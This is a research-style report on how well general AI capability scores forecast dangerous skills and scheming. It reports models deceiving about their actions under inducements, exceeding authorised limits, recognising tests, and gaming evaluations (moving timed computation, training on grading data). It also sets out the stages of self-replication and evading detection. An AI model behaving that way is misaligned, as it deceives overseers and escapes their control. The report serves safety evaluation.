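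How much a model helps someone with harmful aims also depends on its developer's safeguards, and general scores predict their strength poorly. AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, with how well the models resisted attempts to make them answer harmful requests. GPQA scores explained only 9.7% of the variance in resistance, a correlation of about .31 in size. In biology, AISI's experts needed 10 minutes to defeat one system's safeguards and more than seven hours to defeat another's. The two systems were released six months apart. A forecast of misuse therefore needs separate information about safeguards, even if it predicts biological skill well.

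### Self-replication in stages

Autonomous replication combines several skills that ordinary benchmarks test separately or not at all. AISI's benchmark RepliBench (2025) breaks it into stages: a model has to obtain its own weights (the numbers that define it), obtain computing power, copy itself onto the new machines, and keep access to them. Individual tasks include passing a financial company's identity checks and buying computing power from a cloud provider.

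AISI ran 11 of the 20 RepliBench evaluations on models from several years. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. General scores also rose over those years, so they would have predicted the average result fairly well.

The average combines stages with very different results. In the third quarter of 2025, the five leading models did best at obtaining computing power and money, but struggled to copy themselves onto the new machines and to keep access. AISI judged that models were unlikely to replicate themselves in real conditions, where they would have to complete all the stages in order without being detected. It also noted that its tasks are simplified, so a model that passes all of them might still fail outside the test.

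*SOCK* (2025) instead uses five command-line tasks and reports separate levels for replication and persistence. The easier tasks are of limited use for sustained replication. A single average would hide the difference between a model that copies itself easily but loses access to every copy within an hour and one that keeps access to a machine but can't copy itself there.

AISI's breakdown by stage is more than a year old, and at the ECI's recent pace leading models have since gained at least 14 points. Using that gain to update the old results would assume that the late stages improve as fast as the average. If the late stages depend on skills that developers don't train for, they could remain weak while general scores rise. They could also improve suddenly, because developers now train models to set up and maintain software on remote machines. Only new tests of the weak stages can show which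 has happened.

### Why an average forecasts a chain of steps poorly

As with the ten-step attack in the previous section, the chance of completing a chain of independent steps is the product of the chances at each step. A model that is 95% reliable at each of 20 steps will complete the task 36% of the time. At 99% per step, it will complete the task 82% of the time. General scores reward average performance, and two models with the same average can have very different chances of finishing:

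| Reliability at the 20 steps | Average | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| 95% at every step | 95% | 36% |
| 100% at ten steps, 90% at ten | 95% | 35% |
| 100% at 18 steps, 50% at two | 95% | 25% |
| 100% at 19 steps, 0% at one | 95% | 0% |

For a given average, the product of the success rates is largest when the model is equally reliable at every step. If an evaluator knows only that the average is 95%, the chance of completing the whole task could therefore be anywhere from zero to 36%. Similarly, a model that averages 60% across four independent stages of replication would complete all of them at most 13% of the time. If its success rates were 90%, 90%, 40% and 20%, it would complete all four about 6% of the time.

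A general score lets strengths in some areas make up for weaknesses in others. Employers accept this for most jobs, since a technician who writes poor reports may still repair networks well. But when a task is a chain of steps that must all succeed, doing one step well doesn't make up for failing another.

These calculations depend on how reliable models are at single steps and whether their failures are independent. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested both on 544 questions that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each of 18 models answered every question six times. Kelly and colleagues used these answers to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

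| Model | One try at one question | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 25.6% |

GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 have the two highest ECI scores, but they differ by almost 19 percentage points in consistent accuracy, and Claude Fable 5.2 ranks ninth of the 18 models on that measure. About 3 points of the gap come from refusals and answers that ran out of space. Two models ranked next to each other on a general index could therefore differ a good deal in how often they finish a long task.

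Failures on different questions in a family were nearly independent. Gemini 4 Carbon answered 93.8% of questions correctly on all four attempts. If its failures on a family's four variants were independent, it would get .938⁴, or 77.4%, of whole families right. It got 80.5%. This supports multiplying the chances of success on different steps, at least for short questions.

Repeated tries at the same question were far from independent. If they had been, Gemini 4 Carbon's single-try accuracy of 95.6% would imply only a 49% chance of getting a question right on all 16 tries. Models tend to get a particular question right every time or wrong every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded at least once in four tries on 97.9% of questions, barely above its single-try accuracy of 97.8%. METR found a similar pattern on longer tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third of the tasks close to its time horizon,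 always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. An agent that retries a failed step may therefore fail again unless it finds another approach.

Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one earlier model had got wrong, so models would make fewer mistakes on a random sample of easy questions. The models also had no tools and could not check their work, as an agent often can. Still, models tended to do worse on the types of question that people did better on, with a rank correlation of −.64 across 19 types. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, and people did best on that kind of task. Evaluators should not assume they can ignore a step just because any adult could do it.

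AISI's tests on simulated networks show how badly a forecast based on a model's usual reliability can fail. In its 2025 report, AISI found that models still struggled with realistic multi-stage attacks. By June 2026, Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 had done so in 3 of 10. If the steps were independent and equally hard, these results would imply per-step reliabilities of about 98.4% and 96.3%, so a difference of about two percentage points would double the completion rate.

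A second simulation, of an attack on an industrial control system, has only seven steps. If the models were as reliable per step as in the first simulation, Mythos Preview would complete it about 89% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 77%. Mythos Preview actually completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and GPT-5.5 in none. The steps in the two simulations may differ in size, and ten attempts are few, but chance alone would almost never produce gaps this large. The shorter attack evidently poses some difficulty that the longer one does not, and an evaluator could not have predicted it from the number of steps or the success rate on the first network.

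## Do general scores forecast scheming?

Hacking and self-replication are abilities, but scheming, the covert pursuit of unintended goals, also depends on whether a model is inclined to do it. Personnel psychologists also separate ability from inclination in workers, and have found that general mental ability predicts inclination poorly.

### What people can do and what they do

The psychologist Lee Cronbach divided selection tests into tests of *maximum performance*, which show what a person can do at their best, and tests of *typical performance*, which show what the person does from day to day. In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli extended this distinction to performance on the job. As Klehe and Anderson (2007), in *Working Hard and Working Smart*, explain, they named three conditions for maximum performance:

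- workers know that someone is evaluating them;
- they accept an instruction to try as hard as they can;
- the evaluation is short enough for them to stay focused.

When all three hold, nearly everyone tries hard, so differences in performance mostly reflect ability. In ordinary work, people choose whether to work on a task, how hard and for how long, so their performance also depends on motivation. Most real situations lie between these extremes.

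Klehe and Anderson tested the theory on 138 students who spent an hour and a half looking up prices on two retailers' websites, a task so tedious that eight others gave up. Under maximum conditions, the students tried harder, but their effort predicted their results less well than under typical conditions, and their knowledge and skill predicted them better. Klehe and Latham (2008), in *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities*, found much the same for teamwork among 167 business students. Ability and motivation both predicted how well the students usually worked in a team, but only ability predicted how well they worked at their best.

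People's best (maximum) performance is only moderately related to their usual (typical) performance. Beus and Whitman (2012), in *The Relationship Between Typical And Maximum Performance*, pooled the available research and estimated a correlation of .42, which means that maximum performance accounts for about 18% of the variance in typical performance. They also confirmed that ability is more closely related to maximum performance. *Person—Situation Predictors of Maximum and Typical Performance* (2007) studied 96 programmers and 181 cash vault employees and found that general mental ability was related to maximum performance but not to typical performance.

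Most AI benchmarks test maximum performance. Evaluators state the task, ask for a correct answer and often allow plenty of computation, so a general score shows roughly what a model can do at its best. A test of scheming must measure what the model does when it has a choice, and the result is hard to interpret if the model can tell it is being tested.

### Misconduct at work

The closest counterpart to scheming in personnel research is *counterproductive work behaviour*, which includes theft, shirking and spreading rumours. Gonzalez-Mulé, Mount and Oh (2014), in *A meta-analysis of the relationship between general mental ability and nontask performance*, combined 35 studies of this behaviour and estimated its correlation with general mental ability at −.02, which is effectively zero. The estimate is corrected for errors in both the tests and the measures of behaviour, so unreliable measurement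 does not explain it. Personality traits predicted misconduct far better than ability did. Ability had a correlation of .23 with voluntary helpfulness, such as assisting colleagues.

Whether more able workers appear to behave better depends on who reports the misconduct. *There's a problem with assuming the most intelligent candidates make the best employees* (Fradera, 2014) reports that they appeared to behave better when the analysis left out workers' reports about themselves. Able workers admitted to as much misconduct as others, but supervisors and colleagues noticed less of it, perhaps because able workers are better at avoiding detection. An AI evaluator who counts only detected deception could likewise wrongly conclude that capable models are more honest when they are only harder to catch.

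Range restriction may also have weakened the correlation. Criminologists have found that people of higher ability commit fewer offences, perhaps because they foresee the consequences. Fradera suggests that lower-ability offenders are underrepresented in workplaces because truancy or a criminal record kept them from being hired.

Later research has not settled whether ability restrains misconduct. *Inhibitory Effect of General Mental Ability on Counterproductive Work Behavior* calls the evidence mixed at best and argues for an interaction, meaning that the effect of ability depends on some other factor. An average correlation near zero can hide opposite effects in different groups. If ability correlated −.20 with misconduct in one half of a workforce and .20 in the other, the overall correlation would be about zero, but an employer who knew which half a worker belonged to could still learn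 something from an ability test.

### What integrity tests add

Employers who want to predict misconduct can use *integrity tests*, which are questionnaires about past misconduct, attitudes to theft and rule-breaking, or related personality traits. *The Criterion-Related Validity of Integrity Tests* (Van Iddekinge, Roth and colleagues, 2012) analysed 104 studies and estimated a validity of .32 for counterproductive behaviour. If general ability is uncorrelated with both misconduct and integrity test scores, adding the test raises the share of variance in misconduct explained from zero to about 10%.

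However, the validity was .42 when workers reported their own misconduct, .15 when researchers used employment records and .11 when other people reported it. The highest figure is probably too high, since a worker who conceals thefts on the test is likely to conceal them on the later questionnaire. The other two are probably too low, because records and other people's reports miss whatever nobody noticed. If .11 were correct, an integrity test would explain only about 1% of the variance in misconduct. AI evaluators are likely to face a similar problem if they question a model about its honesty, because its answers may predict its answers to other questions much better than its conduct.

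The estimates for overall job performance differ even more. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt put the validity for supervisors' ratings at .41 in *Comprehensive Meta-Analysis of Integrity Test Validities* (1993), which drew on 665 validity coefficients. Van Iddekinge and colleagues estimated it at .15. If general mental ability has a validity of .22 and is uncorrelated with integrity, adding an integrity test would raise the combined validity to .47 by the older estimate but only to .27 by the newer one.

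Van Iddekinge and colleagues found that integrity tests predicted job performance better in studies by test publishers (a validity of .27) than in studies by others (.12), which raised the suspicion that publishers' commercial interests had influenced the evidence. Ones, Viswesvaran and Schmidt replied in *Integrity Tests Predict Counterproductive Work Behaviors and Job Performance Well* (2012) that such a gap can have other causes. They also objected that the new analysis left out many studies and included scales that were not integrity tests. Van Iddekinge's team answered in *The Critical Role of the Research Question, Inclusion Criteria, and Transparency* (2012) that only about 30% of the older studies they could obtain met their inclusion criteria.

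In *On Reconciling Conflicting Meta-Analytic Findings Regarding Integrity Test Validity*, Sackett and Schmitt (2012) compared the two teams' results for job applicants, leaving out self-reports, and concluded that the gap probably didn't come from the exclusion criteria or the statistical corrections. Neither team had documented all its estimates in enough detail to show the real cause. Integrity tests measure something that ability tests miss, but nobody can say with confidence how well they predict behavior.

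### The skills that scheming requires

To scheme successfully, a model has to detect testing and monitoring, plan over many steps and keep a false account consistent. These skills appear to rise with general ability. The evidence in the previous section suggests this for planning, since time horizons on long tasks have grown roughly in step with general scores.

There is also direct evidence on how often models recognise tests. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Fan and colleagues in which reasoning models recognised evaluations 16% more often than other models, and larger models were substantially more likely to change their behaviour when they did. *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage* (Truong, Panda and colleagues, 2026) cites another 2025 study, which found that open models' awareness of being evaluated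 rises predictably with scale. The trend continues in recent models. According to the AI news publication Transformer, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra remarked much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being evaluated. Astra also writes out less of its reasoning, so these remarks may understate the increase in awareness.

A general score should therefore forecast the skills needed for scheming about as well as it forecasts other trained or partly trained skills. But how often a model schemes successfully is the chance that it tries multiplied by the chance that the attempt succeeds. Suppose one model tries to deceive its overseers on 1% of tasks and succeeds in a fifth of its attempts, so it deceives them on 0.2% of tasks. A more capable model that succeeds in four-fifths of its attempts but tries on only 0.1% of tasks will deceive them on 0.08%, less than half as often.

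### Inclination in the models of 2024

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) provide early evidence on inclination in *Safetywashing*, which examines whether developers could pass off ordinary improvements in capability as progress on safety. They calculated a general score for 26 chat models from the first principal component of twelve benchmarks, then measured its rank correlation with many safety benchmarks. Three of these are on ethics, and a higher score on each means safer behaviour or better moral knowledge.

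| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with general capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising moral considerations in everyday situations | .82 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Harmful and power-seeking choices in text adventure games | −.50 |
| Sycophancy | Whether a model repeats the answer a user prefers | −.67 |

The negative signs mean that the more capable models behaved less safely. They made more harmful choices in the games and more often told users what they wanted to hear, even though they knew more about ethics. Knowledge of ethics is an ability, and a general score predicted it well.

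Ren and colleagues describe the two negative correlations as low, which makes sense for their purpose because a developer can't advertise greater capability as safety if it makes the safety score worse. For forecasting, though, a negative correlation is as useful as a positive one of the same size. The general score explained about 45% of the variance in models' ranks on sycophancy, the same share that one capability benchmark typically explained of another. So inclination is sometimes related to general ability.

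The sycophancy result may partly reflect skill, because a model that can't work out which answer the user prefers can't deliberately repeat it. The MACHIAVELLI figure is uncertain. Even if all 26 models were independent, the 95% interval for the correlation of −.50 would run from about −.74 to −.14. Several of the models were related, so the true interval is probably wider. Scores on this benchmark also varied little between models.

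The main reason to doubt that these correlations still hold is the age of the models. The strongest were Mixtral 8x22B and Llama-3 70B, both released in April 2024, and one of the weakest had only half a billion parameters. Reasoning models did not yet exist. Developers have since changed how they train models, and a negative correlation that training produced in 2024 could disappear or become positive under different training.

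### Deception in the models of 2026

A more recent test, *DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), found no consistent relationship between general scores and deception. It gave nine models 1,532 tasks in two versions. The neutral version contained only routine requirements. The other kept the same facts and tools but added an inducement to deceive, such as a threat of replacement, a reward, weak checking or a conflict between goals. A model was counted as deceiving if it misrepresented what it had been told or had seen, for example by claiming to have downloaded a file after a tool reported that the file did not exist. Another language model judged the results, and it agreed with human volunteers in 97 of 100 sampled cases.

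The table shows the percentage of tasks on which each model deceived.

| Model | Tool use, induced | Coding, induced | Long tasks, induced | Long tasks, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 80.6 | 21.9 | 99.5 | 21.7 |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 78.4 | 43.5 | 98.5 | 50.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.6 | 28.0 | 97.1 | 54.7 |
| Grok 4.5 | 54.8 | 40.1 | 99.6 | 3.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 45.5 | 27.3 | 84.7 | 5.5 |
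| GPT-5.6 Sol | 36.8 | 31.7 | 47.8 | 1.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 36.2 | 68.1 | 78.6 | 53.1 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.0 | 64.4 | 83.3 | 58.3 |
| GLM 5.3-Flash | 27.1 | 10.7 | 94.0 | 33.1 |

Xu and colleagues compared these rates with the models' scores on one ordinary benchmark for each type of task. In tool use, the more capable models generally deceived less. In coding, they showed a weak tendency to deceive more. In long tasks, most models deceived so often under inducement that capability could hardly make a difference.

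Models of similar capability also behaved very differently. Claude models deceived more in coding than GPT models with similar coding scores. GLM 5.3-Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol scored about the same on the long-task benchmark, but under inducement GLM deceived on 94% of long tasks and Sol on 48%. An evaluator who knew only their capability would have had to make the same forecast for both.

The table also lets us check whether deception is a single tendency. Ordinary benchmarks nearly always correlate positively, which is why a general score works. For induced deception, the rank correlation is .67 between tool use and long tasks, −.13 between tool use and coding, and −.30 between coding and long tasks. With nine models, none of these differs reliably from zero. Still, a ranking for one type of task would have helped little in choosing the most honest model for another.

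Even a direct test of deception can forecast poorly when circumstances change. On long tasks, the rank correlation between models' deception rates with and without an inducement is −.10. Grok 4.5 deceived on only 3% of neutral tasks, the second-lowest rate, but on nearly all tasks with an inducement, the highest rate. Similarly, people's typical performance is only weakly related to their maximum performance, although in that case the inducement brings out effort instead of misconduct.

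Large differences in models' inclination to deceive also limit how well a general score can forecast successful deception, even if it forecasts skill very well. On neutral long tasks, the most deceptive model deceived 39 times as often as the least deceptive one. Suppose a general score correlates .90 with the logarithm of a model's chance of deceiving successfully when it tries, and is unrelated to how often it tries. If, on the logarithmic scale, the frequency of attempts has three times the standard deviation of skill, the score correlates only .28 with the frequency of successful deception.

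DecepEval measures more than scheming. Shi and colleagues distinguish *strategic* deception, in which a model selects a misleading output because it serves an objective, from *behavioural* deception, a side effect of training. The same false report of a finished download could be either. Inducements raised the deception rate by 42 percentage points on average, which shows that the models were sensitive to incentives but not that they had a plan. Many other tests are further from scheming. All 50 benchmarks that Shi and colleagues surveyed tested whether models make things up, but only 18% tested whether they leave out something important.

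A model's inclination to scheme can also vary with the language it uses. Truong and colleagues tested one open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in six languages, and a second model rated its behaviour from 1 to 10 on five categories related to scheming. The average rating was 2.1 in both Chinese and English, which probably dominate the training text, and 3.2 in Vietnamese. One general score for the model would therefore correspond to several levels of inclination. But the study is small, and translation or the judging model's weaknesses in some languages could have produced part of the difference. The tested model's general ability may also be lower in Vietnamese.

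### One dimension of safety or several?

*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues, 2026) bears on the same question for safety benchmarks more broadly, with many more models. It analyzes answers to 5,255 questions from eight safety benchmarks using *item response theory*, which estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty together, with an S-shaped curve like the one behind the ECI. The paper then applies factor analysis to the estimated abilities of the 134 models with complete data.

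A single factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted the correlations badly. Its RMSEA, a measure of misfit that should usually be below about .08, was .32. Three factors explained 77% and fitted much better:

- **Refusal strictness**, which is how readily a model turns down requests. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones.
- **Truthfulness**, which had almost no correlation with refusal strictness (.01).
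- **Contextual harm**, which combined a set of harmful requests with a test of health questions and correlated .65 with refusal strictness.

A variant of parallel analysis kept only two factors, so the exact number is uncertain. But ordinary benchmarks are much closer to one-dimensional. In Zhu's data, the first principal component accounted for 79% of the variance.

A general score that forecasts one of these safety factors well may be unable to forecast another well. Ren and colleagues found that general capability correlated .81 with TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions and one of the two benchmarks behind the truthfulness factor. The truthfulness and refusal strictness factors are almost unrelated, so if a general score today correlated .81 with the first, it could correlate at most .59 with the second. The real figure could be far lower. AISI's finding that science scores barely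 predicted resistance to harmful requests is consistent with this.

The eight benchmarks test whether models refuse requests and answer truthfully, not whether they scheme. A model could do both in ordinary conversations while pursuing a hidden goal elsewhere. The results count against a general safety score, but they give no direct estimate of how well a capability score forecasts scheming.

### Three OpenAI models

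Successive models from one developer are useful to compare because they share much of their training. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and described it as the world's most intelligent and aligned model. After the Hugging Face incident, the company had built a test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and records whether it exceeds the limits it was given. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, run without the public product's safeguards, attacked or used something outside the authorised target 48% of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did. OpenAI also concluded from its wider tests that Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions.

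The next model reversed the improvement in staying within limits. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but shelved it because it fell short on safety. The model completed hard tasks without help better than the company's earlier models, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). But it was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead without asking users for permission and sometimes turned to outside tools when this might be unsafe.

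General ability rose with each of these models, while their tendency to exceed their authority fell and then rose. The tests may not have been identical, and three models is a very small sample. But a forecast that always moves in the same direction as general ability could not have got both changes right. OpenAI found the problems with GPT-6.1 Astra by testing its behaviour, and the model's greater capability would not have predicted them.

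### When test results are distorted

Job applicants usually distort their results upwards. They try to score as high as they can on an ability test, and on an integrity test they may describe themselves as more honest than they are. If every applicant's score rose by the same amount, the correlation with later performance would not change. In practice, some applicants exaggerate more than others, which acts much like measurement error and usually lowers the correlation.

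An AI model, in contrast, may hold back during a test and appear less capable than it is. If more capable models do this more, the error is systematic, and adding more questions will not average it out. Suppose a general score correlates .80 with a dangerous skill, and a model's measured skill is half a standard deviation too low for every standard deviation its general score is above average. The general score would then correlate only .45 with the measured skill, although it would predict the actual skill as well as before.

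A model that recognises a test of conduct may behave better during it, as an applicant does at an interview. Transformer reports that Apollo Research, an independent evaluator with early access to GPT-6 Astra, concluded that its tests were considerably less informative because the model was aware of being evaluated. The same uncertainty affects comparisons between models. If inclination to deceive were unrelated to general ability, a distortion of half a standard deviation would produce a correlation of −.45 between general scores and measured deception. Capable models would look more honest only because they were better at recognising tests. This could explain Xu and colleagues' finding that more capable models deceived less in tool use, but those models could also really be more honest, and it is impossible to tell which from the deception rates alone.

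## How should general scores be used in deciding which models to test?

Some tests of dangerous capabilities take weeks, so a developer may want to skip them for models with low general scores. Employers face a similar choice, because they cannot try out every applicant. In addition to the correlation between test scores and job performance, they need to know the *base rate*, the share of applicants who would do the job well, and they have to choose a *cut-off score*, below which they reject people.

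### From a correlation to a decision

Any cut-off leads to two kinds of error. Some people pass the test and then do the job badly, and others fail but would have done it well. Raising the cut-off reduces the first kind of error but increases the second, and only a more valid test can reduce both.

In 1939 the psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that show what share of a company's recruits will do well, given the test's validity, the base rate and the *selection ratio* (the share of applicants the company hires). Suppose that half of all applicants would do well. These are the results for three validities:

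| Validity | Recruits who do well if the company hires the top half | If it hires the top tenth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| .22 | 57% | 65% |
| .50 | 67% | 84% |

So even the low recent validity estimate for general mental ability, .22, is useful to a company that can be selective. A test helps less when nearly everyone would succeed anyway. If 90% of applicants would do well and the test's validity is .50, hiring the top-scoring half raises the share who do well only to 97%.

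The Taylor-Russell tables give the proportion of hired applicants who succeed in the job, but leave out the good applicants who were rejected. That omission seldom matters to a company that has filled its posts. For an AI evaluator, rejecting an applicant corresponds to leaving a model untested, and missing a dangerous model is a more serious error than testing a harmless one. Evaluators can use the same mathematics, but they need to estimate how many of the models below the cut-off are dangerous.

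### A screen based on general scores

Suppose that general scores and a dangerous skill both follow a normal distribution and correlate r with each other. Call the top 10% of models on the skill dangerous, and test only models above the median general score. A model whose skill is y standard deviations above average has an expected general score of ry, with a spread of √(1 − r²) around it. The chance that the screen misses it is therefore

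Φ(−ry / √(1 − r²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z. Averaging this over the top 10% gives the second column of the table. The third shows how many models the evaluator would have to test, starting from the highest general score, to miss only 1% of the dangerous ones.

| r | Dangerous models missed by a median cut-off | Models to test in order to miss only 1% |
|---|---|---|
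| .30 | 29% | 96% |
| .50 | 16% | 88% |
| .70 | 5% | 70% |
| .90 | 0.1% | 35% |

In a hypothetical group of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous, and an evaluator tests the 500 with the highest general scores. If those scores correlate .70 with the dangerous capability, the evaluator misses about five dangerous models, and 405 of the 500 tests find nothing. At a correlation of .30, the evaluator misses 29 and would have to test nearly every model to miss only one. A correlation near .30 is realistic for a single benchmark among models released at the same time, though a broad set of benchmarks can predict the capability much more accurately.

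The base rate of dangerous models affects both errors. If only the top 1% of models are dangerous, the median cut-off misses 20% of them at a correlation of .30 and 0.6% at .70, because such extreme models are more likely to have high general scores. But at most 2% of the models tested would then be dangerous.

The base rate of dangerous models also rises quickly, because a skill becomes dangerous at some fixed level and more models pass that level every year. If the average skill rises by one standard deviation, the share of dangerous models rises from 10% to 39%. If general scores correlate with the skill at .70, an evaluator who still tests only the top half of models by general score would then miss 20% of the dangerous ones instead of 5%. General scores currently rise by one standard deviation of recent models in about five months. Testing every model above a fixed general score avoids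 this problem, as long as a given score still corresponds to the same level of skill.

A screen based on general scores can save work only on weaker models, such as small or cheap versions. The newest leading model will exceed any sensible cut-off, so its developer will still have to run the long tests.

### The cost of missing a dangerous model

An unnecessary test costs money and delays a release. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for evaluating most of the serious risks covered in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, the European Union's guide to complying with part of its AI Act. A dangerous model that is missed can reach millions of users, and if its developer has published its weights, nobody can take them back.

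Suppose that missing a dangerous model does L times as much damage as a test costs, and that the test always recognises danger. The test is then worthwhile for any model whose chance of being dangerous is above 1/L. With a base rate of 10%, an evaluator should test this share of models, starting from the highest general score:

| Damage from a miss, in tests | r = .70 | r = .30 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30% | 42% |
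| 100 | 71% | 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 91% | All |

The best cut-off falls as the potential damage grows, and it falls faster when the general score is a poor predictor. For a skill that could contribute to a pandemic, L might be in the millions, and the evaluator should then test nearly every model, even if the correlation is .70.

The extreme figures depend on the far ends of the normal curve, where nobody has checked that it fits. An evaluator doesn't need a correlation to skip a very weak model, because the model fails easy tasks that any attack would require. This reasoning works only for models far below the level of danger.

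### Work samples and staged selection

Employers who want better evidence than a general test provides can use a *work sample*, in which the candidate performs part of the job. A welder might join two pipes, for example. Schmidt and Hunter put the validity of work samples at .54, the highest of any method in their review. In 2005 Roth, Bobko and McFarland pooled more complete data and found .33 after correcting for unreliable ratings. Sackett and colleagues used the same figure in their 2022 revision, where it is only slightly above the figure for general mental ability (.31) and below that for structured interviews (.42).

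Work samples and ability tests still complement each other. Roth, Bobko and McFarland found that they correlate at only .32. At that correlation, the formula for two predictors gives a combined validity of .39 for a work sample with a validity of .33 and an ability test with a validity of .31.

A direct test of a dangerous capability, such as asking an AI model to break into a practice network, is a work sample for the model. It resembles the criterion more closely than a general score does, but the fall in the estimated validity of work samples from .54 to .33 is a reason not to assume that this resemblance makes the test highly valid. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview illustrates several ways such tests can go wrong.

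One is *under-elicitation*, or failing to bring out what a model can do. In a test of making computer code run faster, Claude Opus 4.6 achieved a 190-fold speed-up with the standard scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and work in steps, and a 427-fold speed-up with an experimental one. Anthropic equates a 200-fold speed-up with eight hours of skilled human work and a 300-fold speed-up with 40 hours, so the same model was below the eight-hour mark with one scaffold and far above the 40-hour mark with the other.

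Models can also cheat. In a test of speeding up language model training, Mythos Preview moved the relevant computation outside the part of the program that the evaluators timed. In a forecasting test, it found the grading data and trained on them. Anthropic excluded these runs, but an evaluator who missed them would have overestimated the model's skill.

Cut-offs on direct tests can be as arbitrary as those on general scores. Anthropic considers scores above .80 on its long virology tasks notable. On the first task, Opus 4.6 scored .79 and Mythos Preview scored .81, so the two models fall on opposite sides of the cut-off despite nearly equal scores.

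To limit under-elicitation, Samwald and colleagues require evaluators to draw out a model's abilities at least as well as the people likely to misuse it could. They also require methods that reduce the risk of a model deliberately underperforming. Even a direct test that meets these requirements mostly measures what a model can do, and provides little evidence about whether it is inclined to scheme.

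Work samples are expensive, so employers often use *staged selection*: they give everyone a cheap test and reserve the work sample for those who pass. But the second stage, however accurate, cannot recover anyone the first stage rejected. Suppose a long test recognises nine out of ten dangerous models that take it. If only models above the median general score take it, the two stages together find about 85 of every 100 dangerous models when the general score correlates .70 with the dangerous skill, and 64 when it correlates .30.

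METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, uses stages differently. The developer runs short tests at several points, including each doubling of *effective compute* (training computation adjusted for better methods) and whenever benchmarks reveal new capabilities. It also fully assesses every model before putting it on the market, whatever the short tests showed. A low score on the short tests therefore only delays the full assessment, so modest evidence that the scores forecast its results is enough. If the forecast is wrong, the delay can still be harmful when the developer's own staff are already using the model.

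### "Similarly safe or safer" models in the EU

The EU's Code gives benchmark comparisons a larger role. It is voluntary, but Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, among others, have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Its safety chapter covers models with *systemic risk*, a danger of large-scale harm specific to the most advanced models. Four risks always count as systemic: cyber attacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control.

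A developer can show that a new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a *safe reference model* with regard to one of these risks. Samwald and colleagues set three conditions:

- The developer does not reasonably foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on all relevant lightweight benchmarks, within a negligible margin of error. The developer may disregard small increases in capability that do not materially raise the risk.
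- The developer knows of no difference in the models' design, capabilities, propensities, safeguards or access to tools that could materially raise the risk, and has no other reasonable grounds to think the risk is higher.

The reference model must either have passed a full risk assessment or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025, in which case it may never have been assessed under the Code. In both cases, the developer must know the reference model well and have no reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable. The developer must also allow a wide enough safety margin for uncertainty when comparing scores and characteristics.

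This status mainly exempts a model from outside scrutiny. The developer does not have to bring in independent evaluators to test the model for that risk before release, or give them free access to it afterwards. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, the developer also does not have to publish a summary of its report.

The benchmark condition needs a different kind of evidence from a correlation across many models. If two unrelated models have the same general score, there is a 50% chance that the new one has more of the dangerous skill, however high the correlation is. The correlation affects only how large the difference is likely to be. Its standard deviation is

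√(2(1 − r²))

which is .62 for a correlation of .90 and 1.01 for a correlation of .70. For 95% confidence that the new model is no more dangerous, its general score would have to be 1.1 standard deviations lower in the first case and 2.4 in the second. Among recent models, that is about 6 and 13 points on the ECI. A negligible margin of error is much too small if the benchmarks measure only general capability.

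Two features make the rule more defensible. First, the benchmarks must be relevant to the risk, so a developer assessing cyber risk should use cyber benchmarks, which may predict the skill better than a general score. Second, the third condition encourages developers to compare closely related models, which are likely to share unusual strengths when they come from the same developer. If the parts of their skill that a general score doesn't predict correlate at .80, the necessary margin at r = .90 falls from 6 ECI points to less than 3.

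*The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, gives an example. A developer that trains Claude Opus, Sonnet and Haiku together could demonstrate the safety of Opus, the largest, and rely on that result for the other two if it applied similar safeguards. The case for the rule is strongest here and weakest when a new generation of models is compared with an old one that happens to have similar scores, since a change in training can alter a model's conduct even when its ability stays the same.

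Researchers could get direct evidence by collecting many pairs that satisfy the three conditions, where both models have full test results, and counting how often the supposedly safer model was more dangerous. No such study appears to exist. Developers could supply the data by occasionally running the full tests on models that qualify for the exemption.

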